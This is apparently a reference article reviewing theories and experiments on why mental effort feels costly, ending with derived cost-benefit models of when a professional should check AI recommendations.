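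Their main example is the Stroop task. Participants see the name of a colour in ink of a different colour, such as the word "green" in red ink, and have to name the ink. Reading is such a strong habit that the word wins unless the person exerts control. In the theory, control is a signal that has an identity and an intensity. The identity is the task that the signal supports, here naming the ink rather than reading the word. The intensity is how strongly it supports that task. The expected value of control, or EVC, is

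EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal).

The state is the current situation, including the difficulty of the task and the person's motivation. The outcomes, numbered by i, are the possible results, such as a correct answer or an error. Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) is the probability of an outcome if the person applies that signal in that state. The Σ means that each outcome's probability is multiplied by its value and the results are added up. Cost(signal) is the cost of exerting control, which Shenhav and colleagues assume rises with intensity. The best signal is the one with the highest EVC, and the person keeps to it until circumstances change.

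The value of an outcome includes what it leads to:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ × (the best EVC available afterwards).

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If a correct answer pays 10 cents and leads to another trial worth 5 cents, and γ is 0.9, the answer is worth 14.5 cents.

In the example below, a correct answer earns 10 cents and an error earns nothing. The probabilities and costs are invented, and the example leaves out the future to keep the arithmetic short.

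| Intensity | Chance of a correct answer | Cost (cents) | EVC at 10 cents | EVC at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 50% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Medium | 80% | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| High | 95% | 5 | 4.5 | 14 |

At 10 cents, medium intensity is best, with a net value of 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 cents. Concentrating harder would earn another 1.5 cents on average but cost another 2. At 20 cents, it would earn another 3, so the person should make the extra effort.

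The theory also predicts that people will try harder only if trying makes a difference. Suppose the experimenter paid out 10 cents on a random half of the trials, whatever the participant answered. Every intensity would then earn 5 cents per trial on average, and the best choice would be no control. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested both predictions in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*. People invested more control when the reward was larger and when it depended more on their performance, and each factor had its own effect on the brain's electrical activity. This is good evidence that people weigh payoffs roughly as the formula describes. But we can't infer from it what the cost consists of, because any cost that rises with intensity would lead to the same predictions.

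### A cost of unknown origin

Shenhav and colleagues call the cost of control "intrinsic", citing evidence that people avoid tasks that demand control and, within limits, will delay their goals or give up rewards to do so. This evidence shows that control has a cost, but people would avoid demanding tasks just as much if those tasks kept them from something better. *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017), a later review, acknowledges that it is unclear what limits people's capacity for control and why those limits make control feel costly.

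Otto and colleagues make the same criticism of cost-benefit theories in general. These theories take felt effort as given and explain how people respond to it. Motivational intensity theory, for example, holds that people put in as much effort as a task's difficulty requires, if success matters enough to justify it. Measurements of the heart and circulation support this, because the body's response is greatest when a task is hard but possible and the effort is justified. But the theory does not explain why mental effort is unpleasant.

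Kurzban and colleagues do offer a reason why effort is costly, but their 2013 model covers intensity in much less detail. It lets a person divide attention between two tasks, but it has no counterpart to the table above, where someone who has already chosen a task decides how hard to concentrate on it. Since each theory has something the other lacks, the obvious move is to combine them, with opportunity cost as the missing cost term.

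*Cognitive Control* (2021), a blog post on the philosophy of the brain, favours this combination. It treats the cost of mental effort as a way to make people's decisions reflect what they lose by being bad at multitasking.

Anyone who combines the two theories has to avoid counting the alternative twice. Suppose a task is worth 8 and using a phone is worth 6. Subtracting the phone's value as an opportunity cost leaves the task with a positive value of 2, so the person should stay with it. But the expected value of control also compares activities with each other. If that comparison sets the task's remaining 2 against the phone's full 6, the person will switch to the phone, even though the task is more valuable.

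Lost time raises a similar problem. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* describes recent models in which people weigh outcomes against the cost of effort to maximise their reward per unit of time. These models predict, for example, that people will hurry when good performance earns a reward and slow down when errors bring a penalty. But maximising reward per unit of time already penalises slowness. If the effort cost in such a model is also an opportunity cost, it has to represent the loss of something other than time, such as the use of working memory.

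### Why control is scarce

Opportunity costs arise only because people cannot do everything at once. The traditional explanation is that all controlled tasks pass through a single central mechanism of limited capacity. Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, find this hard to reconcile with how much the brain does in parallel, such as combining hundreds of visual features into one object, or walking while talking. Like Otto and colleagues, they attribute the limit to many tasks using the same representations, the patterns of neural activity that stand for things like words and colours. On this view, control is a response to the limit rather than its cause.

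Sharing representations speeds up learning, and Musslick and Cohen argue that being able to do a task soon is often worth more than being able to do it alongside another task much later.

Experiments on doing two tasks in quick succession give some support to this view. Participants respond to one stimulus and then, after a short gap, to another from a different task. The shorter the gap, the slower the second response. A central bottleneck would explain this delay, but practising the two tasks together can shrink or even eliminate it, and the improvement carries over to similar tasks. Musslick and Cohen attribute the improvement to practice gradually giving each task its own representations. Consistent with this, the degree of separation between two tasks' representations in the brain predicts how much people improve at doing both together.

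If felt effort is an opportunity cost, this kind of practice should also make a task feel easier, because the task no longer blocks others. This is an inference from combining the two ideas, and response times can't confirm it, because people may become faster at a task without finding it more pleasant.

Musslick and Cohen also explain why people do not concentrate as hard as they could. Concentrating hard on an equation strengthens the neural activity that represents it, and this activity persists, so the person is slower to turn to a ringing phone than if they had held back a little.

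The expected value of control requires a cost that rises with the intensity of concentration. An opportunity cost can do this even when the value of the alternative stays the same, because someone concentrating harder is more likely to miss the alternative. For example, if a phone call is worth 6, and someone concentrating lightly misses 10% of such calls while someone concentrating hard misses half, their expected losses are 0.6 and 3 per call.

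### Is control costly in itself?

Not everyone wanted the theories combined. Matthew Botvinick, one of the three researchers who proposed the expected value of control, also wrote *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* with Wouter Kool. Their commentary called the focus on opportunity costs problematic and proposed that exerting control is costly in itself.

One objection to the opportunity-cost account is that an opportunity cost is not enough to produce the feeling of mental effort. A diner who orders the fish may regret it when a friend's lamb arrives. The diner has given up something better, but eating the fish takes no mental effort.

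The 2013 model can handle this case because it covers only what people give up by occupying their executive processes. The diner missed the lamb by ordering the fish, and would have missed it even if their working memory had been empty. This answer is fair, but it narrows the disagreement between the two accounts. Both now agree that there is no felt effort without control. They disagree about whether the unpleasantness of a given amount of control depends on what else the person could use that control for.

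*Effort aversiveness may be functional, but does it reflect opportunity cost* (2013), another commentary, accepts that the unpleasantness of effort may help people choose what to attend to. It objects that the power of real-life distractions has no regular relation to what people would gain by attending to them. For example, a phone buzzing with an advertisement is much more distracting than a pension form that could be worth thousands.

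A defender of the opportunity-cost account can reply that the mind relies on estimates of value. If it learns them from past rewards, as Bermúdez suggests, a phone that has often brought good news will seem valuable even when it brings an advertisement. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A researcher who infers the phone's estimated value from its pull cannot then use that value to explain the pull. The researcher needs an independent measure, such as how much the person would pay to use the phone.

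Flow, the absorbed state that people enter when a challenge matches their ability to focus, is hard for both accounts to explain. Otto and colleagues note that people in this state seem to use controlled processes while feeling little effort. If control were costly in itself, an absorbed chess player should find the game a strain. The opportunity-cost account has the same problem if felt effort depends only on the value of the alternative, because the player is still giving up other activities. It does better if felt effort depends on the ratio of the alternative's value to the task's, since this player values the game far more than anything else. Otto and colleagues also describe the possibility that effort feels worst when people spend a lot of energy and notice little progress.

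### Costs paid in energy

Calling a cost intrinsic does not explain it, but Otto and colleagues review two theories that could. Both trace the cost to the energy the brain uses.

The information-theoretic account measures how far a person has to move from their initial inclination. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of the possible responses before and after the person has processed what they see. When the person ends up certain of one response, the divergence is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is that response's initial probability. Suppose someone in the Stroop task starts with a 90% tendency to read the word and a 10% tendency to name the ink color. Reading the word then requires log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Naming the color requires log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, because going against a habit means moving further from the initial inclination.

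The network control account treats the brain as a network that moves between patterns of activity. Automatic processes use patterns that are easy to reach, while controlled processes need rare or unstable patterns, which take more energy to reach and maintain. On this account, remembering the letter from two steps back would be harder than remembering the letter from one step back because it depends on less stable patterns.

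Mental effort uses little energy. According to Otto and colleagues, only about a fifth of the brain's energy consumption varies with what a person is thinking about. If the brain burns a calorie every three minutes, as Kurzban calculates, the variable part is one calorie every fifteen minutes. Energy use is therefore unlikely to be the reason people dislike mental arithmetic.

Evolution may nevertheless have made the brain limit its energy use more than it now needs to. Fruit flies stop forming one energy-intensive kind of long-term memory when they are starving. When researchers artificially increased the energy supply to neurons in the memory circuits of flies and mice, the animals stored long-term memories better, which suggests that the brain normally limits its energy use even when food is plentiful. These experiments make it credible that the brain rations energy, but they tested memory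 storage in animals, and the brain could ration energy without producing any feeling.

On the information-theoretic account, changing what is in mind takes effort. If effort is an opportunity cost of shared representations, keeping something in mind is effortful because it blocks other uses of those representations for as long as it stays there. Otto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a memory task with frequent updating to one in which they had to hold the same contents for longer. This favours the opportunity-cost account over the information-theoretic one, though the network account can explain it too, since maintaining an unstable pattern also takes energy. Otto and colleagues leave open whether anyone can define an effort cost without appealing to opportunity costs.

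### Different costs at different times

Mental effort may have several costs. Schulze, Aka and colleagues (2025), in *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making*, sort them by when they arise, and argue that researchers need not choose one and reject the others. Doing a tax return illustrates their categories. The entry cost keeps the person from opening the form, because the job seems too daunting even to think about. Once the form is open, the representational cost is the effort of working out what it is asking and keeping that in mind. The meta-cognitive cost comes from choosing a method, such as doing the sums by hand or using software. The algorithmic cost is the calculation itself, which researchers usually measure by how long it takes. The opportunity cost is what the person could be doing instead, such as watching a film, and economists would measure it in money. Afterwards,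 the person remembers how bad the task was, which affects how they approach it next year.

Distinguishing these costs is useful because they need different remedies. A simpler form would reduce the algorithmic cost but do little for someone who never opens the envelope.

Schulze and colleagues also observe that all of these costs arguably involve some sacrificed opportunity, since they all take up mental resources that the person could use for something else. That is true, but any activity that takes time can be described as an opportunity cost. The description becomes a theory of effort only if the cost changes when the opportunity changes.

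### Changing only the alternative

Comparing a dull phone with an exciting one would distinguish the two views, provided that the amount of control stays fixed. In the Stroop example, medium-intensity control costs 3 cents. Suppose that this is the cost when the phone nearby is dull. If the phone is exciting instead, the cost should still be 3 cents if control is costly in itself, but higher, say 6 cents, if the cost is the value of what control displaces.

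It would not be enough to see whether people reduced their effort. If every cost in the table doubled, the EVC at 10 cents would be 3 for low intensity and 2 for medium, so participants should ease off. But they might also turn to the better phone if control had an intrinsic cost, because using the phone is a rival activity with its own EVC. Once that EVC exceeds 5, they should pick up the phone, even though the cost of naming the ink has not risen.

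Asking people how much money they would want for carrying on wouldn't distinguish the two views either. On both views, they would ask for more when the phone was better, because they would be giving up a better phone. The two views should differ only on how much effort people feel at equal concentration.

Even if the feeling of effort stayed the same with or without a phone available, opportunity costs might still explain where it came from. Evolution could have made control feel effortful by a fixed amount, based on the average value of what it displaced in the past. But Kurzban and colleagues proposed a signal that tracks what a person could be doing at that moment, so a feeling that did not change with the phone would count against their proposal.

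## Does a better alternative make a task feel more effortful?

Since 2020, several groups of psychologists have tested the opportunity-cost account by changing what people could do instead of a demanding task. The alternatives clearly affect which task people choose, but there is no good evidence that they affect how well people do a task once they have chosen it. The results on felt effort conflict. People who find their alternatives attractive tend to report more effort or fatigue, but researchers who made an alternative better have mostly failed to change how effortful the task feels.

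### Sums or nothing

If people simply disliked effort, they would always rather do nothing. In *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?*, Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht ran 12 studies of this choice, 11 of them online, with about 1,200 people. On every trial, participants chose between two on-screen decks of cards. In the first two studies, one deck led to Add-3, a task in which four digits appear one at a time and the participant adds 3 to each, so 1729 becomes 4052. The other deck led to ten seconds of doing nothing.

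People chose Add-3 over doing nothing almost 60% of the time. But in a pilot study where 49 people chose between Add-3 and the easier Add-1, they chose Add-3 only 39% of the time. Boredom probably explains the difference, since participants in almost every study rated doing nothing as more boring than the demanding task. Even when the alternative was watching a recording of the Stroop task being completed, people chose to do the task themselves about two-thirds of the time.

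Across all 12 studies, participants slightly preferred effort (d = 0.21), but the confidence interval reached down to zero and the preference disappeared under other rules for excluding participants. The rules matter because Wu and colleagues removed 780 people who admitted doing something else during the study, such as looking at their phones, and these may well have been the people with the best alternatives. In the one laboratory study, the 39 participants also chose effort less often as the trials went on, picking the Stroop task about half the time in the first 40 trials but only 40% of the time over the full 100.

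Wu and colleagues suggest that effort was easier to bear because choosing it meant giving up so little. Their results fit the opportunity-cost account but do not test it, because the studies did not compare how the same sum felt when the alternative was good and when it was poor. Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found doing nothing worse in a room full of things to do than in a bare room. That experiment comes closer to a test, but it concerned boredom rather than effort.

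Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, had each participant make three kinds of choice, 20 times each: Add-1 or Add-3, nothing or Add-1, and nothing or Add-3. A trial took equally long whatever they picked. One group of psychology students took part online, on their own computers. Another group from the same student pool came to a laboratory, where each handed over their phone and sat alone in a room with only a computer. Those who chose to do nothing in the laboratory therefore had little else to do, while those online could turn to other things. The analysis covered 49 people online and 51 in the laboratory.

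Both groups chose Add-3 more often when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was Add-1. The laboratory group chose the harder option more often overall, with an odds ratio of 2.55. A student with a 40% chance of choosing it online would have a 63% chance in the laboratory. The laboratory group preferred Add-3 to doing nothing, whereas the online group preferred doing nothing.

The published confidence interval, 2.30 to 2.84, makes this difference look more certain than it is. An interval that narrow comes from treating all 6,000 or so choices as independent, but only 100 people made them, and each person's willingness to make an effort was fairly consistent from one choice to the next. Students also knew which version they were signing up for, so those who came to the laboratory may have been more willing to make an effort to begin with. An experimenter met them there, and Embrey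 and colleagues note that laboratory participants did not avoid Add-3 even when the alternative was Add-1, which may mean that they were trying to make a good impression. The lack of phones is a poor explanation for that, because neither sum leaves much time to use one.

Even so, the two sets of studies make a good case that people's willingness to take on a demanding task depends on what else they could do. Embrey and colleagues warn against counting this as a success for the opportunity-cost account, since any theory in which people compare their options predicts it. Someone who thinks that control has a fixed, intrinsic cost would also expect people to prefer doing a sum to being bored for ten seconds.

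### Mistakes, and leaving for a video game

Kurzban and colleagues made the bolder prediction that a better alternative would make people worse at the current task. Embrey, Mason and Newell found no sign of this. Accuracy on each kind of sum was the same whatever the alternative, and nearly the same online as in the laboratory. But this was a mild test, because each choice committed people to only ten seconds of work before they could choose the alternative, so they had little reason to divide their attention.

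The same three researchers and Chris Donkin then ran three experiments with stronger alternatives (*On task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*). The first varied pay. Participants did sums and the N-back memory task, and each task was worth either 5 or 50 points. The other two varied enjoyment (Embrey, Mason and colleagues, 2024, *Supplementary Materials*). The main task was the N-back, and the alternative was either a video game (Mario in one experiment, Pong in the other) or counting words. Neither better pay nor a more enjoyable alternative changed accuracy or response times on the main task.

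This is the most direct evidence so far against the prediction about performance, though it does not rule out a modest effect. In the Mario experiment, the estimated difference between the groups is about 2 percentage points for someone who gets 75% of answers right. The interval extends from almost 10 points in one direction to about 4 in the other.

In the Pong experiment, participants could also leave the N-back for the alternative task. The more mistakes they had made in the current block of trials, the more likely they were to leave. According to the supplement, a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate multiplied the odds of leaving by about 1.4. Having Pong rather than word counting as the alternative multiplied them by about 1.6, but with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 5. (The supplement prints identical figures for the effect of trial number, so one of the two may be a copying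 error.) Only the effect of mistakes was reliable, but the game could still have had a large effect. These numbers therefore don't establish the title's claim that errors matter *more* than opportunity costs.

Embrey, Mason and their co-authors propose an alternative theory, error aversion, in which people avoid demanding tasks because they dislike getting things wrong. *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading* (2025) reports a related pattern. Participants solved a rotation problem either in their heads or by offloading it, which took physical effort instead. They tended to offload the next problem after making a mistake in their heads, but did not tend to return to working in their heads after making a mistake while offloading. If people were only avoiding mistakes, they should have switched in both directions. The asymmetry suggests that mistakes have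 a distinct effect when the work is already mentally demanding.

There are other reasons to doubt that errors explain everything. No one controlled how many mistakes people made in the Pong experiment, so mind wandering could have caused both the mistakes and the desire to leave. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that avoiding errors is only part of why people avoid effort. In the 2024 comparison, people in the laboratory chose harder sums than people online, even though both groups were about equally accurate.

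The opportunity-cost account can also explain the finding. A mistake earns nothing, so a run of mistakes lowers what the task is worth. Suppose the N-back is worth 10 to someone who gets everything right, and Pong is worth 6. If that person gets half the answers wrong, the N-back is worth only 5, and switching to Pong is the better choice. To tell this apart from a plain dislike of errors, an experimenter would have to pay people the same whether or not they made mistakes, and see whether they were still more likely to leave after making them.

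Errors also complicate the best earlier evidence on performance, which is Otto and Daw's finding that people made more mistakes when they had recently been earning more. Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history*, repeated the conflict task with 68 people in a laboratory. Accuracy again fell when the average reward rate was high, although response times did not change. But in a follow-up analysis, people's recent accuracy predicted their performance better than their recent rewards did. The two are easy to confuse because only correct answers earned anything, so a run of correct answers also raised the reward rate. Spronkers and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main result, so it needs repeating. Still, the drop in accuracy when rewards are high may have more to do with how well people have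 just been doing than with the value of their time.

These experiments therefore provide little support for the account's predictions about performance. A better alternative did not make people worse at their current task, and the effect of the reward rate has another possible explanation.

### Do people tire faster when leisure is better?

In *The effect of opportunity costs on mental fatigue in labor/leisure trade-offs*, Dora and colleagues (2022) tested the account's prediction about fatigue in four experiments with 430 people, and they published their plans in advance. Participants repeatedly rated how tired they were and chose between a paid task and unpaid leisure. A conference talk by Erik Bijleveld, *Choices between labor and leisure in lab and life*, describes what seem to be the same four studies, in which the paid task was the 2-back and the leisure could be playing with a smartphone.

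In the first experiment, everyone had the same options. The researchers varied the value of the leisure in the second and third experiments, and the value of the paid task in the fourth. In all four, people chose leisure more often as they grew tired, but the changes in value had no detectable effect on how tired they became.

The missing effect on fatigue may not count against the account, because the same changes also had no detectable effect on how often people chose leisure. On almost any theory, people should choose leisure more often when it is better. The most likely explanation is that the researchers had not made the leisure much more valuable to participants, in which case the experiments could not have shown an effect on fatigue either. A convincing null result would need an alternative good enough to change what people choose, without changing how fatigued they feel.

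The favourable result came from differences between people. In all four experiments, those who said they valued the leisure more became more tired while working and less tired during leisure. Bijleveld presents this correlation as in line with the opportunity-cost account, which he calls a promising tool, but his summary does not mention the manipulations that failed. The account does predict the correlation, and finding it four times is encouraging. However, Dora and colleagues had not planned the analysis, and people who like playing with their phones may differ from others in other ways. For example, they may find memory tasks duller, and would then tire of them faster even with no phone in the room.

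For a study outside the laboratory, *Fatigue, boredom and objectively measured smartphone use at work* (2021), Dora, van Hooff and colleagues asked 83 PhD candidates every hour at work how tired and bored they were, while an app logged their phone use. The more tired or bored they were, the more likely they were to pick up the phone. But afterwards they reported more fatigue and boredom. If fatigue is a signal to do something better, acting on it should bring some relief. Perhaps the phone was less rewarding than they expected, or perhaps it was rewarding enough to make going back to a thesis feel worse, as the opportunity-cost account would predict. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

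### Why would sums feel harder beside nothing?

Embrey, Mason and Newell also asked their students how mentally demanding and how boring each task was. In the laboratory, students rated both Add-1 and Add-3 as more demanding when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was the other sum, though the difference for Add-1 only just met the researchers' threshold for significance. They also rated Add-1 as less boring when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was Add-3. Online, the alternative made no difference to either rating.

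The rating of an identical task changed with the alternative, but in the opposite direction to the one the opportunity-cost account predicts. Laboratory participants preferred Add-3 to doing nothing, and they chose Add-1 over nothing even more often, so doing nothing was their least preferred option. A student doing sums therefore gave up less when the alternative was nothing than when it was another sum. On the opportunity-cost account, the sums should have felt less effortful when the alternative was nothing, but students rated them as more effortful.

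The online results don't support the opportunity-cost account either. Online participants preferred doing nothing to doing Add-3, so doing Add-1 meant giving up a better alternative when the other option was doing nothing than when it was Add-3. Add-1 should therefore have felt harder when the alternative was doing nothing, but it did not.

The account could still hold if doing nothing is valuable as rest, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as one of the main alternatives to mental work. But if the students in the laboratory had valued rest more than sums, they should have chosen it. A simpler explanation is that any sum seems demanding compared with no work at all. The question may have encouraged this comparison, because people can judge how demanding one task is relative to another without considering how unpleasant it was to do. If so, the ratings reflect difficulty more than felt effort.

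In the later experiments, participants rated effort and boredom, and the kind of alternative seems to have affected these ratings. Better pay for the alternative had no effect on how the main task felt. Judging by the group names (High, Low and Unequal), some participants could earn 50 points on both tasks and others only 5 on both. The alternative was then worth ten times as much in the High group as in the Low group, but its value relative to the main task was the same. In the Unequal group, the relative value changed as well. So the ratings fit neither the strict version of the account, in which effort tracks the alternative's value, nor the version in which it tracks the ratio of that value to the main task's.

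Ratings of the main task may have changed when the alternative was more or less enjoyable. The published abstract makes no firmer claim, and concludes that there is no strong evidence for the account. *The effect of opportunity costs on cognitive effort*, an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers (Embrey, Mason and colleagues), stated more definitely that the ratings "are affected". The change of wording suggests a small or fragile effect. If the effect is real, it is the closest of these results to what Kurzban and colleagues predicted.

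### The sense of missing out

Rom, Katzir and colleagues (2020), in *On trading off labor and leisure*, report the results most favourable to the account. They measured perceived opportunity costs, defined as the perceived costs of missing out on a tempting alternative. In three experiments, people who had little autonomy in an activity (the sense of acting by one's own choice) felt more strongly that they were missing out, and the more they felt this, the more effortful and less worthwhile the activity seemed. A diary study with 9,994 observations found the same pattern in daily life. In a further experiment, participants could drop out of a task, and the results indicated that opportunity costs caused them to disengage.

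The diary study suggests that the link between feeling that one is missing out and feeling effort isn't limited to laboratory puzzles. But the causation could run the other way. Someone struggling with a tax return may start to think about the film they could be watching because the return has become hard. Bermúdez's account allows for this, since he suggests that the feeling of effort may make alternatives more noticeable. Or both feelings could come from disliking the activity. The dropout experiment is better evidence of a cause, but it concerns quitting, and people can quit a task for something better without the task having felt harder.

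Perceived opportunity cost is also different from the value of the alternative. Rom and colleagues found that people feel more effort when they feel they are missing out. Embrey, Mason and their co-authors found that raising the pay for another task did not make the current one feel harder. Both findings could be true. People may value fifty points for a different memory task without longing for them while they work, whereas they might long for a video game in the next window.

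### A dull book and a steep hill

Eleanor Holton, a neuroscientist, and Richard Holton, a philosopher, raise two more general objections to the account. In *When do we experience effort?* (2026), they argue that cost theorists switch between two meanings of "cost".

In their first example, someone is reading a difficult book for a book club instead of watching television. The reader values the book at 10 and the television at 5, and reading feels effortful. Half an hour later the book is gripping and worth 15. Reading no longer feels effortful, although the television is still worth 5. As with the absorbed chess player, a cost theorist has to say that effort depends on the *relative* value of the alternative.

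In the second example, someone is cycling up a steep hill to a party. The party is worth 10 and the climb costs 5. Then the cyclist learns from two texts that some good friends will be there and that Beyoncé has turned up, which makes the party worth 1,000. The relative cost of the climb is now tiny, but pedalling feels as hard as before. Here effort seems to depend on an *absolute* cost.

Kurzban and colleagues could reply that their 2013 model is about executive processes, whereas climbing a hill mostly takes muscles. They could accept that tired legs produce a feeling of their own. *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* (2026) would support this, since in its first experiment people's ratings of effort rose and fell with their estimated fatigue as they exerted force and rested. Holton and Holton would not be satisfied,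 because they doubt that mental and physical effort can be neatly separated. Running errands with a bad headache, for instance, seems to take both.

Separating the two kinds of effort does not solve the problem, because it also arises with purely mental tasks. Suppose someone multiplies two four-digit numbers in their head for a prize of £10, and then does another such multiplication for £1 million. On the ratio version, the second should feel almost effortless. It seems far more likely that people would gladly do it and find it just as hard. The strict version handles this case, because the alternatives are the same for both prizes. But it fails in the book example, where the effort disappeared even though the television's value did not change.

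The other objection is that many costs influence people without feeling like effort. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks a telling-off from the teacher. That risk may well affect the child's decision, but it does not make watching television effortful. Homework is effortful, and doing it means missing an episode of a programme. Holton and Holton conclude that an account of effort has to explain which costs people feel, and that merely calling effort a signal of cost does not do this.

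Kurzban and colleagues can partly answer this because their account covers only executive processes, and television may leave most of those free. That answer does not work for another of the Holtons' examples, a couple having a furious argument. Both know that the argument is pointless and that they could spend the time better, and arguing surely takes up their attention, yet carrying on is easy and stopping takes effort. A cost theorist would have to say that the couple's unconscious estimate of value differs from what they believe and, as with the phone that buzzes with an advertisement, would need an independent measure of that estimate.

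### Effort as resistance

Holton and Holton's own proposal is that people feel effort when they resist a signal that pushes them to do something. Such signals include pain, hunger, fatigue, boredom, frustration and temptation. Someone who has spent two hours failing to fix a software problem feels a growing urge to stop, and it takes effort to keep going. When they give up, they are just as frustrated, but the effort ends because they are no longer resisting the urge. In the couple's argument, the signal is anger, which pushes them to go on. The child takes the teacher's telling-off into account as a fact, but feels no comparable urge.

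The same explanation now covers both the book and the hill. At first, the reader has to resist the temptation to watch television. That temptation fades once the book becomes absorbing, and Holton and Holton cite recent evidence that engaging with one goal suppresses attention to others. But the cyclist's legs keep aching however good the party is, so the cyclist has to keep resisting the ache.

The Holtons acknowledge that the proposal is circular unless these signals can be identified by something other than the effort of resisting them. They offer no complete list of the signals. They also cannot simply define them as emotions, because they concede that some involve little emotion, such as the fleeting urge to give the wrong answer in the Stroop task.

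A cost theorist's best reply is to adopt the idea of resistance and use costs to explain how strong the resistance has to be, as Bermúdez has already done. In the version of his account that Holton and Holton quote, the feeling of effort represents a person as resisting an impulse to stop, and the strength of the impulse corresponds to the estimated cost of going on. This explains why a cyclist who only imagines a mountain road feels no effort, because they can foresee the cost but have no impulse to stop a ride they have not begun.

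Holton and Holton object that in this version resistance alone accounts for effort, so the costs could be dropped. They also point out that people sometimes resist an impulse to carry on, as when a teenager drags herself away from a video game to eat supper. Bermúdez could accommodate the teenager by widening "an impulse to stop" to any impulse that goes against what the person is doing or trying to do. Dropping the costs would also lose an explanation. The Holtons' account takes boredom and temptation as given, while a cost theorist can explain why a dull task becomes boring when there are better things to do, and why evolution would have given people such impulses at all. The two sides are close on that last point, since the Holtons agree that the signals evolved to guide behaviour.

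The view that effort tracks the value of the alternatives and the view that it comes from resisting temptation often have the same implications. Both imply that a tempting phone should make work feel harder. They differ when an alternative is valuable but not tempting, such as a well-paid but tedious task. That alternative should make the current task feel harder if effort tracks value, but should make little difference if effort comes from resisting temptation.

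The experiments somewhat favour the temptation view, though none was designed to compare the two views. More pay for the alternative had no effect on how effortful the task felt, a more enjoyable alternative may have had one, and the clearest correlations involve leisure that people say they value and things they feel they are missing. So a better alternative probably can make a task feel more effortful, if it tempts the person while they are working. The stronger claim, that felt effort rises and falls with the value of whatever else a person could be doing, failed the one test that varied that value directly through pay.

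## What does the account predict for a professional reviewing AI advice?

None of the experiments on competing activities involved AI advice, and Kurzban and colleagues did not write about it. The predictions below are this reference's own, derived from their account. They start from the pharmacist's choice, with every order, between looking longer at the chart and moving on to the next one.

Checking a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is wrong and the check reveals it. Let p be the probability that the advice is wrong, d the probability that the check catches the error if there is one, and L the loss that catching it avoids. The check takes t minutes. The price of time, ρ, is the value per minute of the best competing use of the reviewer's attention. A check pays when

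p × d × L > ρ × t.

Suppose that one recommendation in 20 is wrong (p = 0.05) and that accepting a wrong one loses 100 points, in whatever units the pharmacist cares about. A full check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, so it is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 points. A brief check takes 1 minute and catches half of them, so it is worth 2.5 points. Subtracting the value of the time each check takes gives the net values below.

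| Situation | Full check | Brief check | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Full check |
| ρ = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | Brief check |
| ρ = 3 | −2 | −0.5 | No check |
| ρ = 3, but L = 300 | 6 | 4.5 | Full check |
| ρ = 1, but p = 0.01 | −1.2 | −0.5 | No check |

The first minute of checking adds 2.5 points and the second adds 1.5. The pharmacist should therefore do the full two-minute check when a minute is worth less than 1.5 points elsewhere, do the brief one-minute check when it is worth between 1.5 and 2.5, and skip checking when it is worth more than 2.5. Across the first three rows, only the rest of the pharmacist's work changes, while the chart and the AI's likelihood of being wrong stay the same.

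The rule leaves out the harm done when a check leads a reviewer to reject good advice. If the full check leads the pharmacist to reject 1% of correct recommendations, and each wrong rejection loses 50 points, the average loss is about half a point. This loss is small here, but it could outweigh the benefit of checking if the AI is much more accurate than the person checking it.

The reviewer's behaviour depends on the value of p that they believe. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a model of how workers use AI, distinguishes the believed success rate, which the worker acts on, from the true rate, which determines the quality that the institution gets. A pharmacist who thinks that the AI errs once in 100 orders, when it really errs once in 20, will skip both checks even on the quietest day.

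Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with an AI model that reviewed short briefs another AI had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The reviewer's prompt spelled out the costs, and Lijo says the result is not direct evidence about people.

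### How long should a check last?

Real reviewers can stop at any point, so they have more to choose from than two checks. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts while other tasks wait in line. They assume that every minute of review removes the same share of the remaining risk. In the symbols used here, with k for the rate at which this happens, a draft is worth checking only if p is greater than ρ/(k × L), and the best length for the check is

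t = (1/k) × ln(k × L × p / ρ).

Setting k to 0.7 per minute roughly matches the pharmacist's example, because one minute of checking then catches half of the errors and two minutes catch three-quarters. With p at 0.05 and L at 100, the best check lasts 1.8 minutes when ρ is 1 and 0.8 minutes when ρ is 2. When ρ is 3, the one-minute check is not worthwhile, but a shorter one is, and the best lasts about 13 seconds. When ρ is above 3.5, no check is worthwhile.

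If the reviewer checks for the best length of time, the formula gives a probability of ρ/(k × L) of accepting wrong advice, which does not depend on p. Doubling ρ, the value of time, doubles this probability. The pharmacist would accept a wrong recommendation in 1.4% of orders when ρ is 1 and in 2.9% when ρ is 2. With a more accurate AI, the reviewer spends less time on each case, so the probability stays the same until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

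Lijo derives the same result from search theory, the mathematics of looking for a target. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and undoing its effects if it is missed takes 600. Checking then takes more time than it saves, on average, once the AI errs in fewer than about 0.85% of drafts. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Few reviewers will have done that before they stop checking.

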